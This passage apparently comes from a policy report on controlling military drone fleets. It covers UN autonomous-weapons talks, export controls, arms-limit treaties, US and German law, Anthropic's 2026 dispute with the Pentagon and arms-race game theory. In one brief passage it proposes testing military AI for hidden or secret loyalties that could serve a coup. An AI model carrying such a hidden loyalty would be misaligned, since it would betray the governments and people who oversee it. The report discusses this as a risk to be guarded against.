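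Much of the software that lets a few people run a fleet also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, drones are not autonomous weapons if a person approves each target, no matter how quickly.

The September report may have widened the definition a little. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts covered only parts "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording covers weapons and technology "operating together" that can find and attack a target. This could include a distant sensor or the program that passes its data to the drones, and governments might then have to review the legality of such equipment before using it. But they would be reviewing whether an army could use the equipment lawfully in war, not who controls it.

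The December draft included one paragraph on manufacturing. Under it, states were not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures. In September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, apparently this one. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The December paragraph would not have limited stocks of drones that an army could use lawfully.

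The largest gap is in peacetime, because the drafts build on the laws of war, which apply only in armed conflict. If a president sent drones against a peaceful demonstration, the drafts probably would not apply, though human rights law and the country's own law would.

### Export controls

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, is one of two groups of countries that coordinate their controls on drone exports. Its 35 members aim to keep missiles and similar delivery systems from spreading. They are supposed to refuse nearly all sales in the strictest category, which covers drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They decide case by case on a second category, which covers other drones with that range.

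The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. Its civilian list includes drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off in strong gusts. Its military list covers drones of any size designed or modified for military use.

| Machine | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar civilian list |
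|---|---|---|
| Small FPV, under half an hour's flight | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Agricultural drone with a 40-litre spray tank | Second category | Usually not covered |
| Shahed-type drone, 50 kg warhead | Second category | Long flight time meets the threshold, though the military list applies |
| Large armed drone, such as the American Reaper | Strictest category | Long flight time meets the threshold, though the military list applies |
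| General-purpose humanoid | Not covered | Generally not covered |

The missile regime covers many drones with spray tanks larger than 20 litres, including agricultural ones, because somebody could use them to spread chemical or biological agents. An agricultural drone that can also drop bombs may therefore need an export licence because of its tank.

Export controls mostly don't cover small drones, because they count as civilian goods. An FPV drone with a warhead is on the military list, but the hobby version usually isn't. Neither are ordinary motors, batteries and flight controllers, though some thermal cameras are. Lowering the thresholds to cover every FPV drone would also require licences for millions of toys, camera drones and spare parts. The Wassenaar controls also exempt software that is already public, including free autopilots. Righetti and Boulanin find that robotics has no specific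 regulation of risky research, unlike nuclear science and biology.

Another weakness is that neither group includes China or Iran, while Russia belongs to both. Each government also makes its own licensing decisions. In 2020 the United States said it would treat many large drones as part of the less strict category, which made them easier to sell. China's own restrictions on parts have probably affected small drones more than either group has.

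Export controls work best on small states that want large drones, and on companies in member countries that fear prosecution. They do little to limit a great power with its own factories. They can slow a rebel group's purchases and raise their price, but are unlikely to stop it from buying a few hundred sets of parts.

### Could a treaty limit the number of robots?

The best precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990. It limited each alliance's forces between the Atlantic and the Urals to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single country could have more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total. The parties exchanged lists of their equipment, let foreign inspectors visit, and destroyed more than 50,000 weapons within a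 few years. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

The limits for each alliance add up to 78,800 weapons. At ten million drones a year, Ukraine makes that many in three days.

Small drones are also much easier to hide than tanks. If 2,000 boxed FPVs fit in a shipping container, a million fit in 500 containers, which would not look unusual at a large port. If a country hid illegal drones in ten of its 1,000 warehouses and let inspectors choose 50 to visit, they would have only about a 40% chance of visiting any of the ten. Finding drones would not prove a violation either, because many would have civilian uses. Americans alone have registered roughly 800,000 drones with the aviation authorities.

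War would make the count outdated almost immediately. If an army uses 10,000 drones a day, an accurate report of its stock on Monday would be off by 50,000 by Saturday, before counting new deliveries.

Long-range drones would be easier to count because they are the size of small aircraft, need launch equipment, and number in the hundreds of thousands at most. Neighbouring small states might be able to agree on such a limit. Bosnia, Croatia and what was then Yugoslavia signed a smaller version of the European treaty in 1996, and its limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft have lasted much longer than Russia's participation in the original. But those countries had just finished a war, and foreign governments were pressing them to comply.

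A numerical limit would also do little to prevent coups. A state defending a long border might need a million drones, but a few thousand could trap a government in its offices, so any limit that armies would accept would still allow enough drones for a coup.

### American law

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as those that protect a ship from a sudden missile attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

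The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Officials review each type of weapon, and the same approval could cover a thousand drones or a million. The directive is an internal policy, so the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and approvals of autonomous weapons. The reports help legislators notice a problem but give them no veto.

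Other laws limit what the military may do at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress permits it. The biggest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law when ordinary means fail. The president largely decides whether those conditions exist.

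Courts can be slow to enforce these limits. President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a federal judge ruled in September that the government had used them illegally. The government appealed.

Neither the Posse Comitatus Act nor the Pentagon directive covers a fleet that belongs to a civilian agency. Customs and Border Protection, for example, flew a Predator surveillance drone over protests in Minneapolis in 2020. A president could avoid the military rules by buying armed robots for a border or police agency, though constitutional limits on the use of force by police would still apply.

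Civil aviation law comes closer to regulating fleets. The standard American rules for small commercial drones let a pilot fly only one at a time without a waiver. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for longer flights that would let a delivery company with a basic permit operate up to 100 drones, with closer scrutiny for larger fleets. These rules are meant to prevent accidents, but the agency already has to consider how many machines one person or company can safely run, and Congress could consider the same question for armed fleets.

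Federal law also bars civilians from flying armed drones without permission, and violators can be fined up to $25,000. A fine of that size would matter to a company but not to a militia planning an attack.

### German law

Germany has stricter limits on domestic use. Except for defence, its armed forces may act only where the constitution expressly permits it. They may help the police fight organised, armed insurgents if the police cannot cope, but must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. Sending armed forces into combat abroad normally needs parliament's consent.

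German soldiers also must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. This duty depends on a person receiving the order. If software receives it, the law needs to place the duty on someone else, such as the officer who activates the machines or the company that programs them.

In Germany, parliament's budget committee has long had to approve military purchases worth more than €25 million. That gives legislators a say over nearly every fighter jet and warship, but the government could order 60,000 drones at €400 each without reaching the threshold. A rule meant to restrain a drone fleet should therefore limit the number of drones that can be bought without approval, as well as their total price.

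### Proposals against concentration of control

A law could require several suppliers by limiting any one company's share of the fleet, so that a hidden loyalty or a hostile chief executive would affect only part of it. Some purchasing programmes already come close to this. Neros's order, the largest in the second round of Drone Dominance, covered only about 23% of the planned drones. But having a dozen manufacturers offers little protection if all their drones take orders through one company's command software, so the limit should apply to that software first. A great power could meet such a limit more easily than a small state, which may have only one supplier willing to sell to it.

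**Legislative consent.** The US Constitution forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. This gives legislators regular power over a president, because soldiers need pay. Robots weaken that power because they don't. In the earlier example of a million patrol drones, pilots cost $1.5 billion a year, but replacing lost drones costs only $20 million. If machines took over all the work, a president might find the smaller sum elsewhere in the budget. Legislators could instead authorize the fleet for a limited time and require the machines' signing keys to expire when the authorization does.

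**Bans on use against the population.** Forethought's tentative proposal would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens. North Dakota's 2015 ban on lethal weapons on police drones also covers drones with a human pilot. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision about a week later after protests. A ban that includes remotely controlled weapons is more useful against a coup, because a leader with fifty loyal operators would not need autonomous ones. Police would lose a way to stop a gunman without risking an officer, so legislators might allow narrow exceptions.

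**Duties on AI suppliers.** Governments could require companies to test military AI for secret loyalties, let outsiders inspect its training, and protect employees who report illegal instructions. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments would have to write these duties into defence contracts or separate laws. The duties would bind commercial suppliers, but not an armed group that uses a downloaded model. The technical safeguards in the previous section would also need legal backing, because a government could otherwise order a version without them.

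### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a military supplier, tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its AI model, Claude. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

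The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military fights. It said existing law and policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, and that a commander could not stop during an operation to ask a supplier for permission. Anthropic replied that current AI was too unreliable to choose whom to kill, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also said its two exceptions had not obstructed any mission so far.

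In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. These interim rulings kept the company out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies work with it.

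OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The company said the contract barred using its AI to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department can weaken that restriction by rewriting its policy.

The Pentagon was right that a chief executive is a poor substitute for a legislature. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another executive might use the same power to help a coup. But the Pentagon's answer relied on rules that a government planning to misuse its forces could change. A law banning the two uses would have applied to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic.

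### Does competition defeat restraint?

Dasdan argues that governments fail to restrain AI for the same reason companies turn higher productivity into more output instead of shorter working hours. Each competitor gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Dasdan's example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly built and used more drones while diplomats discussed limits. Dasdan also rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of the eight dimensions compared in the paper.

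Suppose two rival countries each get a benefit of 3 a year if both limit their fleets, and 1 if both build freely. If only one builds freely, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each country does better by building freely whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3.

The result can change when countries deal with each other repeatedly. If each country promises to build freely forever once it catches the other cheating, a country that cheats gains 2 a year until it is caught and loses 2 a year after that. If discovery takes one year, restraint is the better choice as long as each government values next year's benefit at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, each government must value each year's benefit at least 87% as much as the previous year's. Small drones are so easy to hide that discovery could be slow, and a government that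 fears invasion next spring will not care much about benefits five years away.

Dasdan accepts that repeated play can sustain cooperation under the right conditions. The drone production race between Russia and Ukraine is also weak evidence about whether countries at peace could keep a limit they had already accepted. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, and a country fighting an invasion has less reason to hold back than almost any other.

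Some past limits did hold. The same UN convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and no country has openly fielded them since. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The limits on tanks in Europe worked for more than a decade.

In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia and thought they might need mines to survive. The ban on blinding lasers was easier to keep because armies could do without them. Drones are far more useful than mines or blinding lasers, and Ukraine would not give them up while Russia kept its own. Even if enemies sign a general limit on drones or on autonomy at the front, it is therefore unlikely to last.

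Competition between countries is a weaker argument against limits on domestic use. A country that forbids armed robots from policing its citizens, or requires several institutions to approve their use at home, can still send the same machines against an invader. It might respond more slowly to an armed rebellion, but it would not fall behind a rival abroad. The country can also adopt the rule without any foreign government's agreement. But a leader who wants such a force has a strong reason to oppose the rule, so legislators would probably have to pass it before the fleet exists.
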